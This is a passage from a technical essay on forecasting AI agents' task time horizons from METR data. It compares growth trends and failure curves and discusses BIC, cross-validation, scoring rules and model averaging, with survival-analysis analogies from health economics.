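The fit went wrong partly because it minimised squared errors in the horizon, whereas METR's trend uses the horizon's logarithm. If a curve overestimates GPT-2's two-second horizon a hundredfold, the error is about 3 minutes and adds 11 to the sum of squared errors. A 10% error on GPT-5's 137 minutes adds 188. The early agents, whose steady exponential growth is the main evidence for METR's trend, therefore had almost no influence on the fit. Growth over the last few agents looked like a straight line in minutes, which an S-curve can match because its middle is nearly straight.

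METR gives a more general reason to distrust such fits. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling. For the same reason, early data can't rule out an S-curve with a high enough ceiling.

Ge and colleagues offered their curve to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not as a forecast itself, and they regard continued exponential growth as plausible. They also proposed a second growth trend that explains why growth would level off. It treats an agent's horizon as the product of two technologies, the underlying language system and its training to reason, each of which follows its own S-curve. They proved that a product of staggered S-curves grows exponentially at first, more slowly as each component levels off, and hardly at all after the last one does. In this model, exponential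 growth lasts only as long as new technologies keep replacing those that have levelled off.

In the fitted version, the underlying system passed its inflection in November 2024, and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. The reasoning component can at most double after that, so once the underlying system has levelled off, the whole horizon can at most double from its June 2026 level. Steady growth at the reported 3.6-month doubling time would reach that limit by late September. If METR's November measurements are roughly right, this version also looks doubtful, although adding a third technology could always extend it.

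### The case for acceleration

Doubling times have shortened. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put them at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first eight months of 2025. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days. A forecaster could read this series as continuing acceleration, or as a single speed-up followed by steady exponential growth at the faster rate.

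*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, takes the second view. It attributes the faster pace, then about tenfold a year, to companies spending more on reinforcement learning, which trains systems by rewarding successful attempts. That spending could grow very quickly only while it was a small part of total spending, so the author expected slower growth to return in 2026 or 2027. A doubling time of 3.6 months also means tenfold growth a year, so growth had not slowed by November 2026.

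The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes may also have hidden part of the acceleration, because it made earlier progress look faster than it was. Leading agents crossed it between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a four-minute horizon, and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 59-minute horizon. Horizons doubled about every six months over that period and have grown faster since, even though each doubling beyond 30 minutes seems to require more ability. If the flat stretch is real, growth in agents' underlying ability has sped up more than growth in their horizons. A second flat stretch beyond 30 hours would instead make horizons rise sharply without any change in the growth of ability.

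The main causal argument for continued acceleration is that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, conclude that this is five months ahead of AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress that some of them helped write. All of them now expect AI systems that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

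The speed-up is weaker evidence about time horizons than it may appear, because METR measured it on AECI, an index of Anthropic's benchmark scores. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports the finding. METR cited no decisive evidence about the cause. The time horizon trend had already steepened by August 2025, when Greenblatt wrote, so help from AI since October cannot explain the whole change.

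The AI 2027 curve, an earlier superexponential forecast, rose too fast. A commenter on tdo's post pointed out that it reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had managed 25 minutes that August. According to Kwa, METR's figure for an agent he believed to be Claude Opus 4.5 was 42 minutes, less than a fifth of the forecast. This counts against the AI 2027 curve, but other superexponential curves, such as Moss's quadratic, start from the measured horizons and bend less sharply.

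### Acceleration through comparison with people

Another argument for superexponential growth compares agents with people instead of using a fixed 50% success rate. People also fail long tasks, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring an agent by the task length at which its failure curve crosses the human curve. Horizons measured this way grow faster than METR's, and the post suggests, with substantial uncertainty, that agents will match people at all task lengths around 2026 or 2027.

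The Weibull curve shows why the crossing moves so quickly. Let the agent have horizon h_A and shape κ_A, and let people have h_H and κ_H. The two curves cross where (t/h_A)^κ_A equals (t/h_H)^κ_H, which gives

t = (h_A^κ_A / h_H^κ_H)^(1/(κ_A − κ_H))

If humans have a horizon of an hour and a half and a κ of 0.37, an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours and a κ of 0.6 does better than they do on tasks shorter than about 210 hours. Each doubling of the agent's 50% horizon multiplies that length by six. If the agent's κ were 0.5, each doubling would multiply it by 14, and the factor grows without limit as the two κ values approach each other. A steady exponential trend in 50% horizons can therefore become a superexponential trend in the length of task below which agents do better than humans.

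The same formula also makes the measure fragile. The small difference κ_A − κ_H is in the denominator of an exponent, so a slight change in it can change the horizon enormously. One version of the post is titled *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, which is more than 800,000 years. But Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on this measure would be 35.9 minutes if well-motivated people could do about twice as well as METR's participants on the longest tasks. The author says the date for matching people moves much less, from early to late 2026. METR gives little weight to its participants' success rates because the participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks, so the human curve is the least reliable part of the calculation.

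### Measurements in November 2026

METR's previous suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, too few to measure the strongest agents, so Kinniment and colleagues added much longer ones in their 20 November update. The Information reported that recent agents, including one built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take people about 40 hours, or a work week. The longest horizon had therefore grown about eightfold in the year since Claude Opus 4.5.

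Faisal notes that most human times in the new suite are estimates. Errors confined to the longest tasks would change the slope of the growth trend, because only the newest agents' horizons depend on those tasks. If METR's estimates for week-long tasks were twice as long as they should be, the latest horizon would be 20 hours, and horizons would have doubled about every six months over the past year instead of every four.

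Differences in skill among the people timed on each task can also bias the growth trend. ErnestScribbler points out that if more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, the times recorded for those tasks would be too short relative to those for easier tasks, making growth look slower than it was. He could not test for this with the public data and asked METR for more data.

METR's update also included open-ended work without checkable answers, such as designing new tests of AI systems for METR's own research. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-written designs useful. However, Faisal adds that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came "borderline above the bar" on this task, while every system had been clearly below it a year earlier. There are too few such tasks to fit a growth trend.

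Everyday work inside AI companies may follow a different trend from METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal data from Google and OpenAI with forecasts extrapolated from METR's chart. On the companies' own work, the 80% horizon was about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The forecast horizons were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. If horizons double every 3.6 months, gaps of that size amount to a delay of about a year and a half. Naam also found that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly than forecast between June and October 2026, so the delay may be growing. But the exact ratios are uncertain because he derived the METR-based figures from scores on other benchmarks, without running the agents on METR's tasks.

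The latest horizons weaken several forecasts. Ge and colleagues' single S-curve levels off at about one-twelfth of the reported 40 hours. The seven-month doubling time from METR's original study is now too long. In January 2026, Cotra used the long-run trend, with some allowance for faster growth, to predict a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By March she already thought this forecast was much too conservative, and the reported horizon is at the edge of its top fifth.

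It is still unclear whether growth is exponential or superexponential. If a 40-hour horizon in November 2026 keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach Moss's 730-hour month in about February 2028. That is close to the power law's date of January 2028 and seven months before the date from Moss's exponential trend. But an exponential trend with a slightly shorter doubling time reaches the same date, and an error of a factor of two in the latest horizon would move that date by almost four months. Growth could still be steadily exponential, accelerate mildly, or follow an S-curve with a ceiling well above 40 hours. Nguyen and Fithian dispute how METR converts ability into hours, but they do not dispute the exponential trend itself.

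### Which uncertainty matters more

The table compares the two sources of uncertainty on three forecasts, all starting from a 50% horizon of 40 hours in November 2026. In the failure-curve column, the range for the first forecast comes from the 1.5-fold spread that METR found between reasonable methods for Opus 4.6. The ranges for the other two are the differences between the constant-hazard and Weibull curves, assuming the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The growth-trend column uses the log-logistic curve for all three forecasts and compares the accelerating trend from the earlier table with a return to doubling every seven months.

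| Forecast | Range from the failure curve | Range from the growth trend |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success on tasks of a working month (167 hours) | 2 months | 7 months |
| 99% success on one-hour tasks | 15 months | 10 months |
| 99% success on 40-hour tasks | 15 months | 35 months |

At 50% success, the growth trend matters most to the forecast, and its effect increases with task length. Moss's trends gave dates 31 months apart for a 125-year horizon, while a 1.5-fold error in today's horizon shifts the forecast by two months at any task length.

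At 99% success, forecasts for short tasks depend more on the failure curve than on the growth trend. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has a 99% horizon of 35 minutes under a constant hazard, 10 minutes on the log-logistic curve and 2 minutes on the Weibull. At the current rate of growth, the 99% horizon reaches an hour in February 2027, September 2027 or May 2028, respectively. Each case takes only a few more doublings, so the growth trends have little time to diverge.

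For week-long tasks at 99% success, the curves still differ by 15 months, but the agents need six to ten more doublings. The growth trend is again the larger source of uncertainty, mainly because the doubling time might return to seven months. If we exclude that slowdown and compare only steady 3.6-month doubling with the accelerating trend, the growth range shrinks to eight months, and the failure curve matters more.

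## Whether fit statistics can choose between the curves

Forecasts of 99% success on short tasks depend heavily on the failure curve, so it matters whether existing test results favour one curve over another. Hamilton compared the Weibull and log-logistic curves with the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = −2 ln L + d · ln n

Here L is the probability that the best-fitting version of a curve gives to the observed passes and fails, d is the number of parameters, and n is the number of observations. A lower BIC is better. The first term falls as the fit improves, and the second is a penalty for complexity. Schwarz (1978) proposed this penalty in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model* because choosing by fit alone always leads to the most complex model available. On the same scale, Akaike's older criterion adds 2 for each parameter, while BIC adds ln n, which is more than 2 when there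 are eight or more observations.

### Where BIC comes from

BIC approximates a model's marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over all the values the parameters might take:

p(D | M) = ∫ p(D | θ, M) · p(θ | M) dθ

D is the data, M is the curve, and θ is its parameters. The prior, p(θ | M), describes how plausible each parameter value seemed before anyone saw the data.

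Raftery (1995), in *Bayesian Model Selection in Social Research*, explains how to get from this integral to BIC. With plenty of data, only parameter values close to the best fit contribute much, so the function inside the integral has a single narrow peak. Laplace's method replaces that peak with a bell curve of the same height and curvature. The integral is then roughly the height of the peak times its width. The height is proportional to L, and the width in each parameter's direction shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Taking logarithms and dropping every term that doesn't grow with n leaves

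ln p(D | M) ≈ ln L − (d/2) · ln n

and multiplying by −2 gives BIC.

If all the curves seemed equally probable beforehand, Bayes' theorem converts their BIC values into weights that add up to 100%:

weight of curve k = e^(−BIC_k/2) / Σ_j e^(−BIC_j/2)

With two curves, a BIC difference of 2 gives the better one 73% of the weight, a difference of 6 gives it 95%, and a difference of 10 gives it more than 99%. Raftery calls a difference above 10 "very strong" evidence.

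### A tie between two-parameter curves

The log-logistic and Weibull curves have two parameters each, so their penalties are equal and cancel:

BIC(Weibull) − BIC(log-logistic) = 2 · (ln L(log-logistic) − ln L(Weibull))

The comparison therefore depends only on how well each curve fits METR's tasks. Akaike's penalty would cancel in the same way.

The penalty favors the constant-hazard curve, which has only one parameter. Eight runs on each of METR's 228 tasks make 1,824 observations per agent, which gives it an advantage of 7.5 points over either of the other curves. If each task counts as one observation, the advantage is 5.4 points.

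Hamilton calculated BIC for 14 agents. The Weibull curve did better for seven of them and the log-logistic for the other seven. In his hierarchical model, the log-logistic had a slightly better BIC. He concluded that the available data cannot show which curve is more plausible.

Statisticians have met this problem before. Both curves are straight lines in the logarithm of human time, and they differ only in the function that links the line to a probability:

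- Log-logistic: ln(S/(1 − S)) = −β · ln(t/h)
- Weibull: ln(−ln S) = κ · ln(t/h) + ln(ln 2)

*Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995) describes a study of whether Irish pupils at vocational schools left education earlier than pupils of the same ability and social class at academic schools. The data did not clearly favour any of several link functions, but the choice among them greatly changed the results.

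### Most of the data lie where the curves agree

A run helps to separate two curves only if they predict different success rates at its task length. Suppose the log-logistic curve is correct for the earlier 10-hour agent. The table shows how many independent runs at a single task length would, on average, put that curve 10 BIC points ahead of the Weibull curve.

| Human time | Success, log-logistic (β = 0.83) | Success, Weibull (κ = 0.6) | Runs needed |
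|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.5% | 98.5% | 1,100 |
| 1 hour | 87% | 84% | 1,300 |
| 5 hours | 64% | 63% | 43,000 |
| 20 hours | 36% | 35% | 23,000 |
| 100 hours | 13% | 6% | 180 |

These figures keep both curves fixed. In practice, analysts refit each curve to the data, which brings the wrong curve closer to the right one, so the real figures would be higher. METR has about 1,800 runs per agent, spread over tasks from one second to 30 hours. Its suite lacks the 100-hour tasks that would separate the curves most quickly.

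### Repeated runs are not independent

BIC also counts every run as independent evidence. Runs of the same task agree far more often than independent runs would, as both Zhao and Nguyen and Fithian stress, so eight runs of one task contain less information than eight results from different tasks.

Suppose that one curve is 10 BIC points ahead when an analyst counts all eight runs of every task. Its weight is

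1/(1 + e^(−10/2)) = 99.3%

Now suppose that the runs are perfectly correlated, so an agent passes either all eight runs of a task or none. Seven of the eight runs then add nothing. Counting each task once divides the difference by eight, to 1.25, and the weight becomes

1/(1 + e^(−1.25/2)) = 65%

The true values lie between these extremes. If the correlation between runs is 0.5, eight runs provide about as much evidence as 1.8 independent ones, the difference is 2.2 points and the weight is 75%. Similar tasks from the same family reduce the independent evidence further.

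Changing n in the BIC formula does not solve this problem, because n appears only in the penalty, which cancels between these two curves. Kass and Raftery's warning that n "needs to be figured carefully" and Raftery's suggestion to reduce it when a sampling design is less efficient than simple random sampling therefore do not help here. The double counting is in the likelihood, L, so the analyst has to model the correlation between runs directly, as Barry and Nguyen and Fithian did in some of their fits.

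If every task has the same number of runs, counting each task once reduces the lead without changing which curve is ahead. But a scoring error on one task can put the Weibull curve ahead, even though the error is no evidence about how agents fail. Each failure on a one-minute task moves the 10-hour agent's BIC comparison 2.2 points towards the Weibull curve, which predicts three times as many such failures. If broken scoring makes all eight runs of the task fail, the comparison moves by 18 points, though refitting the curves would reduce the shift somewhat.

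### The prior hidden in BIC

BIC can be calculated without specifying a prior, but only because its derivation drops terms that include the prior. Raftery shows that the resulting error shrinks towards zero if the prior is a bell curve centred on the best-fitting parameter values and contains about as much information as a single observation. For other priors, the error generally remains however much data there is. It hardly matters when one curve has a much better BIC than the other, but it can change which curve ranks first when their scores are close.

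For example, one analyst might initially consider every κ between 0 and 2 equally likely, and another every κ between 0 and 1. The second prior puts twice as much probability near a fitted value of 0.6, so it doubles the Weibull curve's marginal likelihood. If the two curves have equal weight under the first prior, the Weibull has 67% of the weight under the second, even though BIC is the same for both analysts.

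### If neither curve is true

A weight of 99% doesn't mean that a curve has a 99% chance of being right. Schwarz's derivation gives each model a prior probability of being the true one, but neither the log-logistic nor the Weibull curve is likely to be exactly true, since agents sometimes fail trivial tasks and difficulty seems to level off between 2 and 30 minutes. The weights add up to 100% however poor the candidates are. As data accumulate, nearly all the weight usually goes to the curve that predicts the sampled tasks best, even if its predictions at 99% success are badly wrong.

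Kass and Raftery interpret marginal likelihood in a way that doesn't require any model to be true. One can use a model to predict the first result, update its parameters on that result, predict the second, and so on. The log marginal likelihood is the sum of the log probabilities the model assigned to the observed results. On this view, the weights compare the two curves' predictive records, which is a reasonable way to judge curves that nobody believes are exact.

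The data cover only the tasks in the suite, so curves that differ only beyond 30 hours will have the same likelihood. Growth trends have the same problem. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, the predictive scores of four trends differ by at most about six points, while their forecasts differ by years.

### Testing the curves on unseen tasks

Cross-validation measures prediction directly by fitting a curve to part of the data and scoring its predictions for the rest, so a curve that is too flexible scores badly without any explicit penalty. Barry used this method in his March 2026 analysis for METR. For each agent, he left out each family of similar tasks in turn, fitted the curve to the remaining results, and predicted the missing ones. Leaving out single tasks would have been too lenient, because the curve could have been fitted to near-duplicates of the task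 being predicted.

Barry scored the predictions by squared error and by the logarithm of the probability given to each result. The log-logistic curve with one slope for all agents did best on both measures. The Weibull curve, local regression and most versions of the log-logistic curve with separate slopes followed, with similar scores. Predictions kept improving as Barry pulled each agent's slope closer to the average. A single agent's data are apparently too noisy to estimate its slope well.

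For Claude Opus 4.6, Barry's shared-slope estimates imply a slope of about 0.84 and a 99% horizon of about two minutes, more than six times the 19 seconds implied by his standard fit. Both curves are log-logistic, so the 99% horizon would remain uncertain even if that form clearly fit better than the Weibull.

The shared slope's advantage did not come from accuracy at 99%, at least on squared error. For the 10-hour agent, predicting 98.5% rather than 99.5% success on one-minute tasks changes the expected squared error by 0.0001 per run. Predicting 84% rather than 87% on one-hour tasks changes it by 0.001, ten times as much. The logarithmic score is more sensitive to rare failures, but a few faulty easy tasks can dominate it, as they can dominate BIC.

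Leaving out families does not test extrapolation either, because the remaining families cover much the same range of task lengths. Fitting the curves to tasks under eight hours and scoring them on longer ones would be a harder test, but it would still end at 30 hours.

### Aiming a score at one success level

Nguyen and Fithian used scores that focus on a chosen success level. All their scores of predicted probabilities are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. For a success level q, the elementary score depends on a curve only through its q-horizon:

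- A failure on a task shorter than the q-horizon costs q.
- A success on a task longer than the q-horizon costs 1 − q.
- Any other result costs nothing.

At q = 80%, the penalty is 0.8 for a failure below the horizon and 0.2 for a success above it. Suppose the agent completes 90% of tasks of a certain length. Setting the horizon above that length gives an average penalty of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 per run, while setting it below gives 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. If the agent completes only 70% of them, the penalties are 0.24 and 0.14. The total penalty is therefore lowest when the horizon is at the length where the agent's success rate falls to 80%.

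Every proper scoring rule for pass-or-fail outcomes is a weighted mixture of these elementary scores. Squared error, for instance, gives every level the same weight. A Murphy diagram plots the elementary score at every level. If one curve scores better than another at every level, it also scores better under every proper scoring rule.

Because the score at a single level is noisy, Nguyen and Fithian averaged it over the levels within five percentage points of 50%, and did the same for 80%. They also used squared error and the logarithmic score. Combining these four scores with three ways of weighting tasks and families gave 12 measures. They split METR's 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four.

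The shared-slope logistic beat METR's original method on 11 of the 12 measures, all except the 50% score with all tasks weighted equally. Nguyen and Fithian's own two models, the shared spline and the item response model, beat the shared-slope logistic on all 12. Much of the gain came from agents with horizons in the flat stretch. For most individual agents, the difference was too uncertain to rule out zero, so the evidence comes mainly from pooling them. The comparison did not include a Weibull curve, so it leaves Hamilton's tie unresolved.

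### Can any score judge a 99% horizon?

In principle, the elementary score at q = 99% is what a forecaster needs. For the 10-hour agent, the log-logistic curve puts the 99% horizon at 2.4 minutes and the Weibull curve at 31 seconds, so only tasks between those lengths can affect which curve scores better. METR's single-step tasks take at most 30 seconds and its longer software tasks start at about a minute, so only a few of the shortest software tasks fall in that range.

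Each failure on one of those tasks counts 0.99 against the log-logistic curve and each success counts 0.01 against the Weibull, so one failure outweighs 98 successes. With only one-minute tasks, the expected difference between the curves would reach two standard errors after about 700 independent runs if the log-logistic curve were right, or about 2,500 if the Weibull were. Even after that many runs, a single broken task could reverse the result.

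Nguyen and Fithian's measures stop at 80% success. At 99%, their averaging window would extend above 100%, and a much narrower window would bring back the noise that averaging was meant to remove. BIC, squared error and the logarithmic score cover all success levels at once, so a good overall score may be weak evidence about the 99% horizon. None of these methods can currently assess a 99% horizon reliably, mainly because of limits in the data.

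Part of the problem gets easier as agents improve. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the two curves give 99% horizons of about 10 minutes and 2 minutes. METR has more tasks between 2 and 10 minutes long than between 31 seconds and 2.4 minutes, although faulty tasks would still be a problem.

### What fit statistics can do

Fit statistics are much better at rejecting bad curves than at choosing between good ones. If the log-logistic curve is right for the 10-hour agent, about 170 independent runs of 20-hour tasks would put it 10 BIC points ahead of the constant-hazard curve before the 7.5-point penalty, or about 300 runs after it. Putting it 10 points ahead of the Weibull would take 23,000 runs. In Barry's cross-validation, the Cauchy curve did not come close to the best curve, though others did. The Cauchy predicts the most failures on very short tasks, so its poor result gives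 some reason to discount the lowest estimates of reliability.

Held-out tests have also improved estimates near 50%, where there is plenty of data. Forecasters of the 50% horizon have good reason to use the shared slope or the shared spline, because the held-out scores measure accuracy on predictions close to the ones they need.

For curves that remain close, Raftery describes a rule that discards a model only if it is at least 20 times less probable than the best one, a BIC difference of about 6. If eight runs per task were perfectly correlated, a difference calculated as if the runs were independent would have to reach 48. The rule keeps the Weibull curve, which is only slightly behind in Hamilton's hierarchical comparison.

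## Averaging the models or reporting them separately

Hamilton found that the log-logistic and Weibull curves fit equally well, so a forecaster has reason to keep both, and perhaps also the simpler constant-hazard curve. The forecaster can then combine the curves' predictions into one or report each separately.

### Weighting each curve by its probability

The standard way to combine them is Bayesian model averaging:

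p(Δ | D) = Σ_k p(Δ | M_k, D) · p(M_k | D)

Here Δ is the event to predict, D is the test results and M_k is one of the curves. The formula multiplies each curve's prediction by the probability that the curve is right, then adds up the results. Suppose a forecaster gives the log-logistic curve a probability of 50%, the Weibull 30% and the constant-hazard curve 20%. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours, the chance of success on a 100-hour task is 13%, 6% and 0.1% under the three curves, so the averaged chance is 8.3%.

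Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999) argue in *Bayesian model averaging* that analysts who pick one model and proceed as if it had generated the data become overconfident. In their examples, averaging also predicted new data better, but the gain can be small. When they sorted patients with liver disease by risk, 81% of the patients that averaging placed in the high-risk group died, compared with 75% and 72% for two methods that picked a single model. David Draper called this result "hardly a rousing victory" in a comment published with the article, and calculated standard errors of five or six percentage points on each figure.

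The method assumes that one of the candidate models is true. If none is, the weight still ends up on a single model as data accumulate, even when a mixture of them would predict better.

### Choosing weights by held-out prediction

Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, recommend a different method for cases where the true model is not on the list. Stacking chooses the weights w_k that maximise

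Σ_i log( Σ_k w_k · p(y_i | y_−i, M_k) )

where y_i is one result, y_−i is all the others, and the weights are non-negative and add up to one. Each curve predicts a result that it has not seen, and the score goes to the blend of predictions. Bayesian model averaging scores each curve on its own. If one curve predicts short tasks well and another predicts long tasks well, stacking can keep both, however much data accumulates.

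Stacking assumes that future tasks resemble the held-out ones. With METR's data, an analyst would also have to hold out whole families of tasks, as Barry did.

Stacking can't reliably weight curves that agree wherever there are data. Suppose the log-logistic curve is right and all of an agent's 1,800 or so runs are on five-hour tasks. Moving all the weight to the Weibull curve would lower the total log score by only about 0.2 on average, far less than the random variation in the score. The fitted weights would depend mostly on chance and on a few results from the shortest and longest tasks.

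The true model may also differ from every possible blend of the candidates, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge and *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* (2018) repeats. Suppose the real failure curve is a Weibull with κ = 0.8, and the candidates are the constant-hazard curve and a Weibull with κ = 0.6. Matching the real success rate requires a weight of 48% on the κ = 0.6 curve for five-hour tasks but 20% for 36-second tasks, so no fixed weights match both.

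### Three averages for a 10-hour agent

Now give each of the three curves a weight of one third, again for the agent with a 10-hour horizon. The 99% horizon is 8.7 minutes under constant hazard, 2.4 minutes on the log-logistic curve and 31 seconds on the Weibull. One might expect "the average 99% horizon" to be a single number, but there are at least three candidates:

| What the forecaster averages | 99% horizon |
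|---|---|
| Success probabilities | 1.7 minutes |
| Logarithms of the three horizons (geometric mean) | 2.2 minutes |
| The three horizons in minutes (arithmetic mean) | 3.9 minutes |

The first figure, 1.7 minutes, is the task length at which the three curves' average success rate is 99%. The curves predict failure rates of 0.2%, 0.8% and 2.0% at that length, and the Weibull curve contributes about two-thirds of the risk. The arithmetic mean of the three horizons, 3.9 minutes, depends mainly on the constant-hazard curve, whose 8.7-minute horizon is much longer than the other two. The averaged failure rate on a 3.9-minute task is 1.7%, so anyone who treated 3.9 minutes as the 99% horizon would be accepting nearly twice the intended risk.

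Bayesian model averaging gives 1.7 minutes, which is the right figure for a forecaster who wants to know how long a task the agent has a 99% chance of completing. The geometric mean is useful for forecasting dates, because it averages the number of doublings by which the 99% horizon lags the 50% horizon. The curves put that lag at 6.1, 8.0 and 10.2 doublings, with a mean of 8.1, and halving the 50% horizon of ten hours 8.1 times gives 2.2 minutes. The arithmetic mean is the expected length of the 99% horizon in minutes, which few decisions require.

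The averaged probability applies to one task at a time. To forecast a run of tasks, a forecaster has to work out the answer under each curve and then average, because the agent follows the same unknown curve throughout. The chance of completing 1,000 tasks in a row is about 14% under the constant-hazard curve and close to zero under the other two, so the averaged chance is nearly 5%. Using the averaged probability of 99% for every task would instead give 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%.

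On very long tasks, almost all of the average comes from one curve. For a 1,000-hour task, the log-logistic curve gives the agent a 2.1% chance of success, the Weibull 0.002%, and constant hazard less than one in 10^30. With equal weights the average is 0.7%, and more than 99.9% of it comes from the log-logistic curve. The forecast is therefore about 2.1% multiplied by the weight on that curve, which is 0.2% for a weight of 10% and 1.3% for a weight of 60%. How the forecaster divides the remaining weight between the other two curves hardly matters.

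### What averaging gains and loses

A reader given separate forecasts still has to weigh them, usually without saying how. Averaging makes the weights explicit and produces probabilities that are consistent with each other, so a forecaster can use them to bet or to calculate expected costs.

Averaging also gives a range that better reflects the uncertainty. The variance of an averaged forecast is the average of the curves' own variances plus the variance between their predictions. For example, the three curves predict lags of 22, 29 and 37 months between 50% and 99% success, which have a standard deviation of six months. If each curve's own forecast had a standard deviation of five months, the averaged forecast would have one of almost eight.

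An interval from a single curve can also mislead because the curve's formula may make it narrow even far from the data. Health economists have found this when extending survival curves past the end of a trial. *How Uncertain is the Survival Extrapolation?* compared seven common curves and found that long-term uncertainty about the hazard could grow, shrink or stay constant, depending on the curve.

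The main objection to averaging is that when the models fit equally well, the data don't change the weights the forecaster chose. The 0.7% chance of success on a 1,000-hour task comes from giving each curve a weight of one third. Equal weights are not neutral, because they depend on which curves the forecaster includes. For example, adding a second log-logistic curve with a slightly different slope would raise that family's share from a third to a half and the forecast to about 1.1%.

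Averaging does not correct errors that all the candidate models share. For example, none of the three curves has a reliability ceiling. Adding the 99.5% ceiling that METR tested lowers the averaged 99% horizon from 1.7 minutes to 37 seconds. Reweighting the original curves would give a figure that low only if nearly all the weight went to the Weibull. In a thesis on health economic models, Strong proposes adding explicit terms for structural error to the parts of a model where it might arise. The calculation then accounts for these errors, though someone still has to judge how large they are.

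An average can also give a forecast that matches none of the models. A company planning 500 attempts at 1,000-hour projects would expect three or four successes from the 0.7% figure. The log-logistic curve implies about eleven, and the other two imply none.

### How health economists extend survival curves

Drug trials often end while many patients are still alive, but a treatment's value depends on how long they live. NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, therefore relies on survival curves fitted to the trial data and extended beyond the trial. Common choices include the constant-hazard, Weibull and log-logistic curves. *Prevalence and Impact of Immature Survival Data on Decision Making* found that 41% of NICE's cancer appraisals relied on immature survival data.

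Latimer (2011), in *NICE DSU Technical Support Document 14*, guidance from the institute's Decision Support Unit, warns that BIC and similar tests don't assess how well a curve predicts the period after the trial. He asks analysts to justify the extended part of the curve separately, using longer studies, biology or clinical opinion. The log-logistic curve needs particular care because it often has a long tail. Latimer reviewed past cancer appraisals and found that in the vast majority, analysts had not chosen their curves systematically. Rutherford, Lambert and colleagues (2020), in *NICE DSU Technical Support Document 21. Flexible Methods for Survival Analysis*, later added guidance on more flexible curves.

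A breast cancer study shows how far apart the curves can be. In *Survival Extrapolation Incorporating General Population Mortality Using Excess Hazard and Cure Models*, Sweeting, Rutherford and colleagues (2023) used data on 686 German patients followed for at most 7.3 years. They fitted seven curves to those with lower-grade tumours and extended each to 30 years. Their estimates of the average time lived over those 30 years ranged from 7.5 to 14.3 years.

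The two curves at the extremes fitted worst, so they could have been excluded on fit alone. But the gamma and log-logistic curves fitted almost equally well, scoring 840.2 and 840.3 on Akaike's criterion, an even closer tie than most between failure curves for agents. By year 20, the gamma curve's hazard had risen to 2.9 times the average rate in the study, while the log-logistic curve's hazard had peaked and was falling towards the death rate of the general population.

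Sweeting and colleagues then built in the general population's death rates, so that no curve could predict that cancer patients would die less often than other people. The estimates remained widely spread. The range shrank only when they also allowed for some patients being cured. It then ran from 13.5 to 17.5 years, most of which lies above the original range. This narrower range depended on an assumption about cure that the trial was too short to confirm. Forecasters of AI agents have no outside benchmark as reliable as a national life table. The closest is METR's data on people, who had weak incentives to finish long tasks.

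Jackson, Thompson and Sharples (2009), in *Accounting for uncertainty in health economic decision models by using model averaging*, tried averaging on a different decision, whether to repair a swollen abdominal artery (an aneurysm) by open surgery or by a newer, less invasive method that works from inside the blood vessel. A trial had followed patients for three years on average, and an economic model extended the results over the lifetimes of 74-year-old men. Three of the effects in the model were doubtful. For example, six patients had died of their aneurysm after the newer method and one after open surgery, a difference that might have been chance. Keeping or removing each of the three effects gave eight versions of the model.

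The probability that the newer method was worth paying for, at £20,000 per year of healthy life, was 1.1% with all three effects in the model and 52% with none. Averaging the same eight versions, fitted to the same data, gave 6.9% with weights from Akaike's criterion and 35% with weights from BIC. BIC penalises extra parameters more heavily, so it favoured the versions without the effects. Jackson and colleagues preferred the 6.9%, arguing that BIC suits a search for a simple true process, whereas mortality among these patients is complex.

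The same problem arises with failure curves whenever the candidates include the one-parameter constant-hazard curve. Suppose there are 1,824 runs and both rival curves fit better than the constant-hazard curve by 5 points on the BIC scale before any penalty. The constant-hazard curve then gets 10% of the weight under Akaike's criterion and 64% under BIC. For the 10-hour agent, the averaged 99% horizon is 1.2 minutes with the Akaike weights and 3.2 minutes with the BIC weights.

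Jackson and colleagues had no data to inform some choices, such as whether 5% or 8% of patients would die within a month of open surgery in ordinary practice. They note that averaging is still possible in such cases, but the weights have to come entirely from prior beliefs, preferably obtained from experts by a rigorous procedure.

### One family that contains the rivals

An analyst can build a larger family of curves that contains all the candidates and estimate where in that family the true curve lies, instead of averaging a few separate curves. This turns structural uncertainty into uncertainty about a parameter. Yao and colleagues would ideally take this approach, and *A Framework for Addressing Structural Uncertainty in Decision Models* (Jackson, Bojke and colleagues, 2011) proposes it for health economics.

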